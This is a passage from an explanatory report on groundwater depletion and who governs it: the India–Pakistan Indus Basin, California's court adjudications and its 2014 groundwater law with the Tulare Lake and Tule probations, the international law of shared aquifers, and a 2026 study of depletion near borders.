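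Most of this pumping harms people on the pumper's own side of the border. As in Kansas, a well has little effect beyond a few miles, so wells around Ludhiana, in the middle of Indian Punjab, don't drain Lahore. Wells near the border can affect the other country. The Bari Doab, a tract of land between two rivers, includes both Amritsar in India and Lahore in Pakistan, about 50 kilometres apart. *Understanding groundwater dynamics of the depleted aquifer in the Indus Basin*, by Khan, Rahman and colleagues, combines satellite data, monitoring wells and a groundwater model to map depletion in the Pakistani part.

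The rivers connect the two sides of the border over longer distances. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and gives Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India now uses most of the eastern rivers' flow before it reaches the border. This leaves less water in the Ravi downstream to recharge the aquifer around Lahore, but the treaty sets no shares of groundwater.

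In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. Pakistan rejected this because the treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it. That June, a court of arbitration formed under the treaty ruled that India's announcement did not end the court's authority to hear an existing case. India replied that it had never recognised the court. The dispute concerns rivers and dams. Even when fully in force, the treaty did not require either country to limit groundwater pumping near the border or tell the other how much it pumped.

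## California: users who made their own rules, and a law that gives basins a responsible agency

California has put somebody in charge of limiting groundwater pumping in two different ways. Around Los Angeles, pumpers negotiated their own limits in court between the 1940s and the 1960s. In 2014 the state legislature made local agencies responsible for most of the other heavily used aquifers, and let the state step in where those agencies failed. (Californians call an aquifer, or a group of connected aquifers that officials treat as one unit, a basin. They divide the largest basins into subbasins.)

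### How pumpers around Los Angeles agreed to cut back

Elinor Ostrom wrote her 1965 dissertation on West Basin, an aquifer under the coastal suburbs southwest of Los Angeles, and returned to it and neighbouring basins in *Governing the Commons*. Cities, water companies, oil refineries and farms had pumped so much from West Basin that its water level fell below sea level. By the 1940s seawater was moving inland through the aquifer, turning the wells near the coast salty first.

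Nobody knew how much water anyone was entitled to. Landowners and cities that supplied customers had different kinds of claims, and a user who openly took other people's water for five years could gain a right to it. A pumper who cut back alone might lose the water and also weaken her legal claim.

A case further inland showed how users could agree to pump less. Pasadena sued the other users of the Raymond Basin in 1937, and the judge asked state engineers to measure the basin. In 1943 they reported that users were pumping about 29,400 acre-feet a year, while the basin could supply about 21,900. Once the pumpers had a single set of figures, nearly all of them agreed to cut back in proportion, and the court made the agreement binding on everyone in 1944.

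Three West Basin users filed a similar suit in 1945 against nearly 500 others. Overpumping was much worse there, because the basin could supply only about 30,000 acre-feet a year, roughly a third of what people were pumping. The users argued for years before reaching an interim agreement in 1955, which took effect only after the holders of 80 percent of the rights had signed. A condition like this removes most of the risk in the earlier model, where a farm that cut its pumping alone lost $1,225. The final judgment in 1961 capped pumping at about 64,000 acre-feet a year and also bound the city of Hawthorne, which had refused to sign. Users of the neighbouring Central Basin had watched this and took less than four years, from 1962 to 1965, to settle on a cut of about a fifth.

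An official called a watermaster records what each party pumps and publishes the figures every year, so the parties can check on one another. Ostrom found that few of them broke the rules.

West Basin's pumping cap is still about twice what the basin receives naturally. Public agencies make up the difference by injecting fresh water into a line of wells along the coast, which also keeps seawater out of the aquifer. In 1959 voters created a district that charges pumpers for each acre-foot they extract and uses the money to buy water for the two coastal basins.

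Few places could copy this. An aqueduct had brought Colorado River water to the region since 1941, so a city that pumped less groundwater could buy more imported water. Most of the big pumpers were cities and companies, which could pass the cost on to customers and afford lawyers for 16 years. Seawater intrusion was also a warning that nobody could blame on a dry year. The users wrote the rules, but they relied on state engineers for the measurements and on a court to bind the holdouts.

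The Raymond Basin judgment also divided the water according to past use, which gave pumpers in other basins the same reason to pump heavily that Kansas irrigators have now.

### What the 2014 law requires

The San Joaquin Valley, in the middle of the state, accounts for 62 percent of California's reported groundwater pumping. It has thousands of farms and little spare river water. In the drought of 2012 to 2016, farmers there pumped more, household wells failed and the land sank. The legislature passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) in 2014.

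The Act's main duties apply to the 90 or so basins, out of 515 in the state, that the California Department of Water Resources ranks as high or medium priority, based partly on how many people and farms depend on them. The Act exempts most basins where a court has already settled the water rights, including those around Los Angeles.

Any local public body with responsibility for water or land use could become a groundwater sustainability agency, alone or with others. Most are irrigation districts, water districts, cities or counties. An agency can register wells, require meters, limit pumping and charge fees. It must also write a plan to avoid six "undesirable results":

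- falling water levels
- shrinking storage
- seawater intrusion
- worsening water quality
- sinking land
- harm to connected rivers and wetlands

Each of these counts only if it is "significant and unreasonable". The local agency proposes the threshold, and the state reviews it. An agency does not have to repair damage from before 2015.

Agencies in the 21 basins with the worst overdraft had to submit plans by January 2020, and the others by January 2022. According to the California Department of Water Resources' *Groundwater Sustainability Plans*, agencies have 20 years to reach sustainability, so their deadlines are 2040 and 2042. They must report every year and complete a fuller evaluation at least every five years.

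The Act does not require a single agency or plan for each basin, and management was most divided in the basins that most needed one manager. According to figures in the California Department of Water Resources' *SGMA Update*, the 21 worst basins submitted 46 plans, while 63 others submitted 65.

If the Department finds a plan inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board (the State Water Board) may put the basin on probation. Pumpers then have to report what they pump and pay fees to the state, and the largest must install meters or use an approved alternative. Probation does not limit pumping. When it placed its second basin on probation, the State Water Board explained that it can impose restrictions only through an interim plan, at least a year later and after another hearing. Local agencies are required to act, as Kansas's districts now are, but the state can choose whether to intervene.

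### The first probations

By January 2024, the California Department of Water Resources had approved the plans for 71 basins and found those for 13 incomplete and 6 inadequate. All six basins with inadequate plans were in the San Joaquin Valley. In a later round covering 16 basins, it approved the plans for 15 and rejected one.

On 16 April 2024 the Board put the Tulare Lake subbasin, which covers most of Kings County, on probation. It was the first basin to be given that status. The neighbouring Tule subbasin followed on 17 September. Pumpers in both must pay $300 a well and $20 an acre-foot. Under the State Water Board's *Tule Subbasin* rules, the Board can also charge those who report late 25 percent a month, up to three times the annual fee.

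The Board later excused anyone who pumps 20 acre-feet a year or less, except near an important canal in Tule. The State Water Board (2026) estimated that this would release 44 percent of Tulare Lake's pumpers, who together use less than 1 percent of the water, and 49 percent of Tule's, who use about 1 percent.

Elsewhere the threat of probation was enough. The Board gave Kern County's agencies extra time, then accepted that their plans were on track. It returned the subbasin to the Department in September 2025, according to the State Water Board's *Kern County Subbasin avoids probation under SGMA and returns to DWR oversight*. The Delta-Mendota agencies replaced their separate plans with a single one, and the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin* records that they avoided probation in April 2026.

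In Tule, probation at first had the opposite effect. The Board had excused pumpers under two local agencies, Delano-Earlimart and Kern-Tulare, from fees and reporting because those agencies were managing their areas better. Others then tried to qualify separately. *Tulare water managers brace for state action on excessive groundwater pumping* (2026), from the valley water news site SJV Water, reports that six agencies became twelve, some of which sued each other. Board member Laurel Firestone said in April 2026 that the incentive had "kind of backfired". Exempting the agencies that do well is fair to their farmers, but it gives every district a reason to leave a struggling group even though the basin needs one plan.

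Most of the Tule agencies have since agreed to write a joint plan, which they expect to finish in June 2027. The state may act sooner. The Office of Sustainable Groundwater Management's *Sustainable Groundwater Management Act* (2026), a set of slides that the Board's staff showed local managers in July, gives a timetable for adopting a first interim plan in April 2027. That plan could ban nearly all pumping around the Friant-Kern Canal, which carries river water to farms and towns. Sinking land has damaged the canal, and repairs would cost an estimated $797 million.

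The ban could reach two miles from the canal, across citrus and pistachio orchards, according to SJV Water's *State poised to nix pumping along Friant-Kern Canal in Tulare County*. One agency's manager had said "that's never gonna happen" about such a ban two days before the meeting.

### The Kings County lawsuit

In the Tulare Lake subbasin, a lawsuit kept the state from carrying out probation for more than a year. The Kings County Farm Bureau sued in May 2024, and that September a county judge barred the Board from carrying it out anywhere in the subbasin.

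On 29 October 2025 a state appeal court reversed that order. It also told the trial court to dismiss the Farm Bureau's core civil claims, according to *SWRCB Authority & SGMA Enforcement* (2025), a summary by the law firm AALRR. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clears way for state intervention in local groundwater management* points out that the state may still have to exclude "good actors", agencies that manage their own part of a basin properly. In February 2026 the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Farm Bureau's director, Dusty Ference, said this narrowed the lawsuit but did not end it, according to SJV Water's *State supreme court declines to hear groundwater case out of Kings County*.

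Ference was right. On 12 August 2026 the trial court issued a new order barring the Board from enforcing probation in the areas of two local agencies, Tri-County Water Authority and Southwest Kings. Probation applies everywhere else in the subbasin (State Water Board, *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates*, 2026). Judge Burns heard two days of argument on the rest of the case in October and gave no date for a ruling (Lopez, *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling*, 2026).

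The appeal court largely upheld the state's authority, but the delay meant that pumpers' first reports were not due until May 2026, two years after probation began. The Board needs those reports before it can design limits. Meanwhile, the local agencies have all begun requiring some or all of their pumpers to register and meter their wells, but they still disagree about how much pumping is safe. KVPR (2025) reported that two neighbouring agencies in northern Kings County had proposed very different limits.

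### What farmers and towns want

More than 20 Tule farmers went to Sacramento in April 2026 to ask the Board to excuse them from fees and reporting. Jim Morehead, who had stopped farming 60 percent of his land to save water, asked why the state needed up to $12 million in fees when it expected oversight to cost $6 million. Pam Sola said the fees threatened her family's 125-year-old farm. The Board refused unanimously but agreed to review the fees, according to SJV Water's *State board denies requests by Tulare County farmers to be exempted* (2026). The Board had already halved the charge per acre-foot in 2024 after protests. In July its staff proposed raising the charge to $35 under an interim plan.

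At $20 an acre-foot, a grower who pumps 3 acre-feet an acre pays $60 an acre, too little on its own to close many orchards. Losing the water would cost far more. Mike George, who chairs a new agency in southeastern Tulare County, expects at least half of its irrigated land to go out of production, according to SJV Water's *'Brutal' groundwater plan may be only path forward for Tulare County growers*.

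The managers' best objection is technical. Clay layers compact when the water level drops below the "critical head", and they can keep compacting for years after the level stops falling. Board staff calculated that levels in parts of Tule would have to rise by 175 feet (53 metres) to reach the critical head. Local managers call this unrealistic and say the state approved plans for other sinking areas without applying the same test. If so, Tule's farmers have a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but that does not stop the land from sinking.

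People who depend on shallow household wells have the opposite complaint. *California puts another farm area on groundwater probation* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that groups representing rural communities around Tule supported probation because they feared the damage from waiting. These households usually lose their water first, because irrigation wells are deeper. In an invented example, a house has a well 200 feet deep, an orchard next door has one 900 feet deep, and a plan lets the water table fall from 150 feet to 230. The house's well would go dry while the orchard kept pumping. The plan could still meet its targets if the agency had judged such losses reasonable. The Board's interim plan for Tule may therefore limit pumping where household wells are at risk.

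### What the measurements show

The table uses figures from the California Department of Water Resources' *California's Groundwater Semi-Annual Update* (2026). Each year runs from October to September, and 2022 was the last year of a drought.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Central Valley groundwater (million acre-feet) | −5.8 | +7.4 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| Land sinking by more than 0.1 feet (square miles) | 4,400–5,400 (range for 2020–22) | 2,400 | 2,200 | 3,100 |
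| Wells reported dry | 1,383 | 382 | 166 | 106 |
| New irrigation wells | 1,760 | 1,278 | 731 | 643 |

These figures mostly follow the weather. Storage rose in two wet years and fell again in 2025, when rain was below average and reported pumping increased from 11.5 to 12.8 million acre-feet. Dry wells are much rarer than during the drought, although reporting is voluntary and many go unreported. The drop in new irrigation wells may be partly due to the Act, but the Department also lists higher drilling costs among the causes.

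The record looks better or worse depending on the starting year. Since 2015, water levels have risen by at least 5 feet in 48 percent of monitored wells and fallen by more than 5 feet in 14 percent. But 2015 was in the middle of a severe drought. Between 2005 and 2025, water levels trended down in 45 percent of wells and up in only about 10 percent.

The Department also gives three different totals for the Central Valley's loss since 2019: 8.1, 7.8 and 5.4 million acre-feet. The 7.8 million leaves out 2019, a wet year, while the 5.4 million includes it. Both seem to contain a mistake. From 2022 on, the Department had three estimates for each year instead of four, and its published medians are exactly what one gets by counting the missing estimate as zero, which halves the loss for 2025. The table above uses the median of the three real estimates, which gives a loss of about 6.2 million acre-feet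 (7.7 cubic kilometres) from 2019 to 2025.

The agencies' own actions are a better test of the Act. They have listed 1,963 projects and other measures, but only 154 reported any water supply benefit in 2025, totaling about 690,000 acre-feet. Measures to reduce demand accounted for 189,000 acre-feet of that, or about 1.5 percent of the year's pumping. The true figure is probably higher, since reporting is patchy and farmers like Morehead have cut back on their own. Even so, agencies have mostly tried to find more water before asking anyone to use less.

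### Pumpers in charge, with 20 years to finish

That preference is not surprising, since pumpers or their representatives sit on many of the agencies' boards. In June 2024, with probation approaching, board members of the Eastern Tule agency were still arguing over whether farmers in sinking areas should have to install meters and report their pumping. Aquafornia's *Sparks fly as Tulare County agency is accused* (2024) reports that the agency was accused of being "unable and unwilling" to curb overpumping.

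The law probably could not have passed without local control. Farmers also know which fields to stop irrigating first, and the pumpers around Los Angeles governed themselves well. But those pumpers had imported water to replace what they gave up, and a court that could bind everyone. San Joaquin Valley farmers have much less spare water to buy, so their agencies have to tell voters or landowners to farm less. George's willingness to do that suggests local boards can impose deep cuts, at least when the alternative is a state plan.

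The long deadlines make it easier to put those cuts off. By the same arithmetic as in Kansas, a basin that steadily reduces its overdraft to zero over 20 years loses as much water as it would in 10 years at the starting rate. A basin that changes nothing for 15 years, then cuts steadily to zero in the last five, loses 17.5 years' worth and still meets the deadline. The Act requires progress targets every five years, which should expose a basin that is delaying its cuts if the state enforces them.

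A slow schedule gives families time to pay off orchards and find other work, and it may be workable in a basin with plenty of water left, but it is too slow for Tule. Part of the subbasin sank 7.7 feet (2.3 metres) between June 2015 and July 2025, the most anywhere in California and all of it after the Act took effect.

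## The international law of shared aquifers

California could make an agency responsible for each basin because its legislature makes law for the whole state. Nobody can do that for a transboundary aquifer, one that lies under two countries. The countries have to agree on any limits themselves, and only a handful of the world's several hundred shared aquifers have their own treaty. Elsewhere, governments rely on general water treaties and on customary law, the rules that bind countries because countries have long treated them as binding. They can also consult draft articles that UN lawyers finished in 2008, but governments have never turned these into a treaty.

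### Why river law stops short of many aquifers

Countries have made treaties about rivers for centuries, but the resulting law fits aquifers badly. A river flows one way, so everyone knows who is upstream, and a new dam can change the flow within days. A government may need drilling and chemical tracers to find out whether an aquifer crosses its border. Pumping can reverse the direction of groundwater flow, so each country can take water from the other. The effect of a well may take decades to reach the people it harms.

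The main global treaty on rivers is the UN Watercourses Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in 1997, but it didn't get the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2014. It requires countries to share a river equitably, avoid significant harm to one another and give notice of planned works. It covers groundwater only where the surface water and groundwater form a "unitary whole" and normally flow to a "common terminus", such as the same stretch of sea. This usually includes an aquifer that feeds a river, but not a fossil aquifer that lies under a desert and feeds no river.

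The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that prepares draft treaties, had worked on the text of the UN Watercourses Convention since the 1970s but did not address groundwater until 1991, according to *The interplay between the UN Watercourses Convention and the Law* (Sindico and Movilla, 2018). When the Commission finished its draft in 1994, it added a resolution recommending that countries apply the same principles, where appropriate, to "confined" groundwater.

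The word "confined" has caused confusion. The Commission used it for groundwater with no connection to surface water, whereas hydrologists use it for groundwater held under pressure. An aquifer under pressure may still feed a river many miles away, so it can be confined in the hydrologist's sense and still fall under the Convention.

### Treaties that reach further

The 1992 Water Convention of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers any surface water or groundwater that marks, crosses or lies on a border, including aquifers with no connection to a river. Members that share water must make agreements with one another and set up joint bodies to carry them out. In 2012 the members adopted model clauses on groundwater that neighbours can copy into an agreement. Any UN member has been able to join since 2016, and in 2018 Chad became the first country from outside the UNECE region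 to do so. India and the United States have not joined, so the Convention does not bind them.

Loures (2011) singles out the European Union's regional system as an interesting example. Under the EU's Water Framework Directive, average yearly pumping may not exceed what an aquifer can supply after meeting the needs of the rivers and wetlands it feeds. The European Commission or another member country can sue a government that fails to comply in the EU's Court of Justice. In 2021 the court ruled that Spain had failed to count all the pumping around the Doñana wetlands. That aquifer lies entirely within Spain, but Portugal could go to the same court over an aquifer the two countries share, an option few countries outside the EU have against a neighbour.

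### What the draft articles require

The International Law Commission returned to groundwater in 2002. After briefings from hydrologists at UNESCO and other bodies, it sent the General Assembly 19 articles in August 2008. The *Draft articles on the Law of Transboundary Aquifers, with commentaries* (2008) apply to any aquifer with parts in more than one country, whether or not it feeds a river. Mechlem (2008), in *International Law Commission Adopts Draft Articles of a Transboundary Aquifers Convention*, welcomed them as a landmark for a resource that international law had neglected. Loures points out, however, that the articles bind countries only where they restate customary law.

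Countries must use a shared aquifer in an equitable and reasonable way, though not necessarily equally. Governments have to weigh nine listed factors, including how many people depend on the aquifer in each country, how much each part contributes to recharge, and whether other water is available. The weight of each factor depends on the aquifer, but drinking water and water needed to prevent starvation get special regard.

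This rule permits depletion. The International Law Commission reasoned that rivers refill while most groundwater is more or less non-renewable, so it asked countries to plan for the greatest long-term benefit. If an aquifer still receives water, countries must not pump it so hard that it stops functioning, but they may pump faster than it recharges. Fossil aquifers don't have even that limit, and two countries may empty one if they share the benefits fairly. The Commission's view of groundwater is too pessimistic, given the recoveries in Bangkok and Arkansas. Still, planned depletion makes sense where nothing will refill the aquifer, because the water would otherwise stay in the ground for good.

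Each country must also take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to the others. The Commission counts harm as significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The duty requires care, so a government that took sensible precautions has not broken it if harm still follows. It must then act to reduce the harm, but the articles leave compensation to other rules of international law.

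States that share an aquifer must regularly exchange their readily available data and use their best efforts to collect more where little is known. They must monitor the aquifer, jointly if possible, using methods that make their figures comparable. A state may charge for data it has to collect, and it may withhold anything vital to its defence or security.

Before a country carries out or permits works that may have a significant adverse effect on another, it must assess the effects as far as practicable and notify the other government. If the two disagree about the effects, they must consult and, if necessary, negotiate. They may ask an independent panel to establish the facts, but neither can force the other to accept a panel.

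The river convention has nine articles on planned works and makes fact-finding compulsory. The Commission wrote only one such article on planned works for aquifers because it found too little practice among countries to build on. Stephen McCaffrey, a law professor who had led the Commission's earlier work on rivers, disputes this reasoning in *The International Law Commission Adopts Draft Articles on Transboundary Aquifers* (2009). He argues that much of the world's groundwater is connected to rivers, so what countries do about rivers should largely count as practice for aquifers. He also complains that the draft never defines pollution, and thinks it should be clear that salt water drawn in by overpumping qualifies.

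The 2008 articles are weakest on who would run the aquifer. Countries "should" set up joint bodies and must set up joint management "wherever appropriate", but each may also write its own plan. A shared aquifer could therefore remain without an owner even if every government followed the articles. McCaffrey thinks that managing shared groundwater alone is futile and could lead to overuse, as on Hardin's pasture. An older model text, the Bellagio Draft Treaty of 1989, would have had countries create a joint commission to prepare a plan for their aquifer. The International Law Commission cited it only for its definition of an aquifer.

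### The dispute over sovereignty

Article 3 gives each country sovereignty over the part of an aquifer under its territory and requires the country to exercise that sovereignty in accordance with international law and the other articles. The river convention contains nothing similar.

McCaffrey objects that an aquifer is rock with water in it, and only the rock stays in place. A country can have sovereignty over the rock, but the water may have come from a neighboring country and may be flowing back. He compares the water to migratory birds. In 1920 the US Supreme Court rejected Missouri's claim to control birds that had not been in the state the day before and might be in another state the day after.

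He also examined the treaties and declarations that the Commission listed in support of Article 3. Only two concern fresh water, and neither refers to sovereignty over shared water. The case law supports the opposite view. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between countries, decided a case between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube. The court relied on the idea that countries along a river have a community of interest in it and equal rights to use it.

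Some of the governments behind Article 3 believe that water belongs exclusively to the country where it is found. This view reminds McCaffrey of the Harmon Doctrine, named after a US attorney general who advised in 1895 that his country owed Mexico nothing for water taken from the Rio Grande. The United States later abandoned the doctrine. In a second article, *The international law commission's flawed draft articles*, McCaffrey (2011) calls the idea of sovereignty over part of a shared aquifer "novel and potentially dangerous".

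Defenders of Article 3, which affirms sovereignty over aquifers, reply that governments would not have accepted the draft without it. In 2005, a member of the International Law Commission asked for sovereignty over natural resources to appear somewhere more prominent than the preamble. Many governments then insisted on an explicit article, some of them arguing that groundwater belongs to a country just as its oil does. When the Commission debated the final version in 2008, one speaker called Article 3 crucial to the balance between a country's rights over its resources and its duties to its neighbours. The Commission made one concession to critics by requiring countries to respect international law as well as the draft articles, which were all the 2006 version had mentioned.

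Sovereignty also fits groundwater better than it fits a river, because most of the water under a large country is out of reach of its neighbours' wells. Near the border, however, a country that owned whatever water was under its land at any given moment could pump hard, draw in its neighbour's water and own that too. This would apply the Texan rule of capture to countries. The rest of the draft forbids it, so Article 3 read in full gives governments no such right, but McCaffrey fears that some will rely on its first sentence alone.

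The concession has still not led to the global treaty its defenders hoped for. It may have helped in South America, where four countries put similar wording into their own agreement.

### Ten wells near a border

Suppose country A lets a farming company drill ten wells near its border, each like the one in the USGS example at the start. A town in country B has a well 3 kilometres away. The ten wells together lower the water level there by about 60 centimetres in the first year and 7 metres over ten years. Suppose also that the town's water level falls by 12 metres in total over the decade, because B's own farmers pump too and several years are dry.

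B first has to show that the same aquifer lies under both countries. It then has to show that A's wells caused 7 of the 12 metres, and for that it needs to know how much they pumped. If A never metered them, it has no records to hand over. The area is far too small for GRACE to measure. B's experts could estimate the pumping from satellite images of the company's fields, and A's experts would no doubt dispute the estimate.

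The harm must also be significant. A drop of 60 centimetres might not qualify, but a drop of 7 metres probably would if it left the town short of water. B therefore has its strongest case ten years late, when the water would recover only slowly even if the pumps were switched off.

B must also show that A failed to take appropriate measures. If A studied the likely effects, warned B and spaced the wells sensibly, it may have met its duty even though the water level fell. A can also argue that its use is equitable because its people have no river to draw on, and that B's farmers are lowering the water under A. B's best answer is that its town needs the water for drinking, while A's company uses it to grow crops for sale.

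Even with this evidence, B may have no court to take it to. The draft articles name none, because the International Law Commission thought an article on disputes would be necessary only if governments began turning the text into a treaty. The ICJ can hear the case only if A consents, either for this dispute or through an earlier treaty or declaration. Hungary and Slovakia agreed to take their dispute there. If both A and B belong to the Watercourses Convention and the aquifer feeds a shared river, B can demand a fact-finding commission after six months of failed talks, but A does not have to follow the commission's recommendations.

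At the ICJ, B would rely largely on customary law. A 2010 case, in which Argentina complained about pulp mills on the river it shares with Uruguay, suggests how that might go. The Court held that a country must assess an industrial project that risks significant harm to a shared resource, and found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in time. But Argentina could not prove that the mill in operation had damaged the river, and the mill stayed open. Damage to an aquifer is usually harder to prove than damage to a river.

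The duty to give notice works even less well if ten farmers drill one well each. Each well adds about 70 centimetres of drawdown over a decade, which may be too little to trigger the duty. If a country requires no permits for farm wells, its government may never make a decision that it could give notice of. Farmers depleted Punjab's groundwater in roughly this way. The duty to plan for the whole aquifer would cover the ten farmers' pumping, but B would have to persuade A to write such a plan and enforce it.

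### Eighteen years in the Sixth Committee

The International Law Commission recommended that the General Assembly first take note of the articles and encourage countries to base their own agreements on them, and later consider a treaty. The matter went to the Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions and includes every member country. The table draws on the Commission's guide to its own work.

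| Year of resolution | What the Assembly did with the articles | Next debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Took note of them and encouraged countries to take them into account in their own arrangements | 2011, to examine what form they should take |
| 2011 | Repeated the encouragement | 2013, to examine their final form |
| 2013 | Commended them to governments as guidance for agreements | 2016 |
| 2016 | Commended them again, and made UNESCO's technical help depend on the recipient country's consent | 2019 |
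| 2019 | Repeated the 2016 wording | 2022 |
| 2022 | Repeated the 2016 wording | 2026 |

The Assembly took the first step immediately but has never taken the second. Since 2013 it has not even included the question of final form in its instructions for the next debate.

Governments disagreed about a treaty before the Commission had finished its work, and they still disagreed in 2019. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Argue Whether to Codify Texts on Transboundary Harm, Aquifers* reports that delegates that year debated whether to write a binding convention or leave the text as it was. Portugal has favoured a convention, while the United States prefers separate arrangements for each aquifer. Without a convention, a country whose water is draining away can only point to guidance that its neighbour is free to ignore. The United Nations' *While Management of Transboundary Aquifers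 Critical for 2030 Agenda Success* reports that delegates in 2016 wanted flexibility for each country's situation and region. By then, more governments were openly saying they did not want a convention.

Legal disagreement over whether the aquifer articles overlap with the river convention is another obstacle. The International Law Commission's *Shared natural resources* records that some members thought the articles essentially covered groundwater unconnected to rivers. Others pointed out that many aquifers are connected to rivers, so one country might apply the convention and its neighbour the articles to the same water. Chusei Yamada, who led the work, proposed giving the aquifer rules priority, but the drafting committee thought it was too early to decide. Sindico and Movilla explore treating the two texts as a package.

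Negotiators could probably settle the overlap with a clause like Yamada's, but the lack of political interest is harder to fix. A convention would bind only the countries that joined, and a country that gains from pumping near its border has little reason to join. Still, a convention would probably have included an article on disputes, which country B needed most.

The item returned in autumn 2026. The UN's *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session* lists it as item 86 for meetings scheduled from 5 October to 20 November. The result was still unclear in early December. The Assembly adopted all six earlier resolutions on the articles between 7 and 18 December, so a seventh would probably come in the same period.

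### The Guarani agreement

The Guarani aquifer lies under about 1.1 million square kilometres of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. The four governments signed an agreement on it in August 2010, less than two years after the Assembly first commended the draft articles. The preamble cites the Assembly's resolution. The governments agreed to use the aquifer equitably, avoid significant harm, exchange data and notify one another of works that might have cross-border effects. They also affirmed that each country controls its own part, much as Article 3 of the draft articles does.

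The agreement sets no limit on pumping. It provides for a commission of the four countries to coordinate their work and make recommendations in disputes, and leaves the procedure for arbitration to a later protocol. It entered into force only in November 2020, after all four had ratified it.

According to the United Nations, Brazil's representative spoke for all four countries at the Sixth Committee in 2022 and called the agreement the first document of its kind. It was the first treaty between national governments to build on the draft articles, though local authorities around Geneva had jointly managed a shared aquifer for decades. There is little public record of what the four governments have done under the agreement since 2020.

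The agreement also began under easy conditions. When the countries signed it, Brazil did more than nine tenths of the pumping, most of it far from the borders, and nobody was running short because of a neighbour. That is a good time to make rules, because no country has to give anything up. But it also makes the agreement weak evidence of whether countries already draining an aquifer would accept the same terms, or whether these four would keep to them in a serious dispute.

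### The UN Water Conference

Governments meet in Abu Dhabi from 8 to 10 December 2026 for a larger UN conference on water, hosted by the United Arab Emirates and Senegal. The UN held its first water conference in 1977 and its second in 2023. Massoud and Al Mahmoud (2026) report in *UN backs UAE plan for water summit* that a General Assembly committee backed the two hosts' proposal in November 2026 to hold one every three years.

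One of the conference's six themes is cooperation, including over shared water. Finland offered to lead that discussion with Zambia, according to IISD's *UNGA adopts six themes for UN 2026 Water Conference*. Ethiopia, which is upstream of Egypt on the Nile, said that countries should handle shared water issues with their neighbours or within their region. Russia objected to linking water with peace and security. The 2023 conference produced voluntary pledges, and a regular conference would give governments more occasions to make them. Any treaty based on the draft articles would still need the support of governments that have put off the decision since 2008.

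## Shared aquifers in practice: a global test, then Geneva, Disi and the US–Mexico border

A worldwide study led by Marc Müller, a water researcher at United Nations University, and published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026 found that depletion is on average no greater in shared aquifers than in comparable aquifers within a single country. If governments behaved like the herders on Hardin's pasture, shared aquifers would run down faster. But depletion in shared aquifers lies closer to the border, according to Asadullah's *Shared Aquifers, Border Hotspots*, the university's announcement of a policy brief based on the paper.

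### Does a border make depletion worse?

Governments have done little to manage shared aquifers together. There are 426 known shared aquifers and 568 cases of two countries sharing one (an aquifer under three countries can count three times). Only 11 percent of these cases have a working arrangement, and under 5 percent have a treaty. *Cross-border groundwater impacts and joint management interventions* (Sterckx, Maass-Morales and colleagues, 2026) sets out the UN's test for a working arrangement. Countries must have a joint body, joint plans or objectives, and formal contact and an exchange of data at least once a year, but they can meet these requirements without pumping any less.

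The team had to compare shared aquifers with similar domestic ones. If shared aquifers lay under drier or more heavily farmed land, the effects of climate and farming would look like effects of the border in a simple comparison of averages. Matching reduces this problem by comparing each shared aquifer only with domestic ones that resemble it. It can correct only for differences that researchers have measured.

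The answer changed while the work was in progress. *Groundwater Depletion and water competition in transboundary aquifers* (Müller, 2025), a conference abstract, used 170,000 wells and found no significant average difference in depletion between shared and domestic aquifers. A second abstract, *Enhanced groundwater depletion near borders in transboundary aquifers* (Müller, March 2026), used more than 100,000 wells and reported that shared aquifers were depleting significantly faster than matched domestic ones. The published paper, which supersedes both abstracts, again found no difference. These changes suggest that the average depends on which wells and which domestic aquifers go into the comparison. All three versions found more depletion near borders, so that result looks firmer.

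The cases of Kansas and Punjab make the lack of an average difference less surprising. In both places, a single state government could have limited pumping but for decades did not. A border can make depletion worse only where a government would otherwise have limited pumping, and most governments do not restrict pumping from farm wells.

### Farms, rivers and borders

Müller first read the cluster near borders as a sign of competition, with each country racing to pump before the other. By 2026 he explained it mainly by geography. Many borders follow rivers or cross river plains, where farmers find flat land, shallow groundwater and canals. They would probably farm there even without a border. The March abstract attributes most of the pattern to this physical setting.

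Comparable domestic aquifers show no such pattern, but that does not show which explanation is right, because only a shared aquifer can have a border and a river plain in the same place. The Kansas evidence also counts against a strong race to pump, since farms there increased their pumping by only about 2 percent in response to their neighbours. But an average can hide competition in particular places, and a well drilled because the land is a river plain lowers the water across the border as much as one drilled out of rivalry.

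How much a well lowers the water across a border depends on its distance from that border. Nearly half of the groundwater use in shared aquifers is within 100 kilometres of a border, according to United Nations University's notice for a talk by Müller, *Spatial Patterns of Groundwater Use and Depletion in Transboundary Aquifers*. Few wells affect water that far away. Most of the cross-border damage that Sterckx and colleagues could trace originated within 25 kilometres of the border.

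In the 2025 abstract, Müller sorted the pairs of countries by how close their irrigated land lies to the border and how much they depend on the aquifer. In about half the pairs, farms are close enough to lower each other's groundwater levels. In most of those, the aquifer is small and supplies only a minor part of national irrigation, so an agreement on pumping need not burden either country much. About 20 percent of the cases are hotspots, where the two countries' wells strongly affect each other and the aquifer lies under a large part of the irrigated land in both. Müller suggests limiting pumping by zone there. The remaining pairs have little reason to negotiate limits, though they may want to share data.

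Proof of actual harm is rare. Sterckx and colleagues searched the literature on shared aquifers for cases where data or modelling linked an action on one side of a border to damage on the other. They found ten such cases, eight involving pumping and two involving pollution. They also found ten cases in which both sides had taken joint measures. Together, the cases came from 18 aquifers, three of them shared by states or regions within one country.

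The true number is certainly higher. The researchers searched mostly in English, and almost 90 percent of their cases came from aquifers shared by high-income countries, which have more monitoring wells. Where both sides pump heavily, it may also be impossible to tell whose wells caused which effects, as in the earlier example of ten wells near a border.

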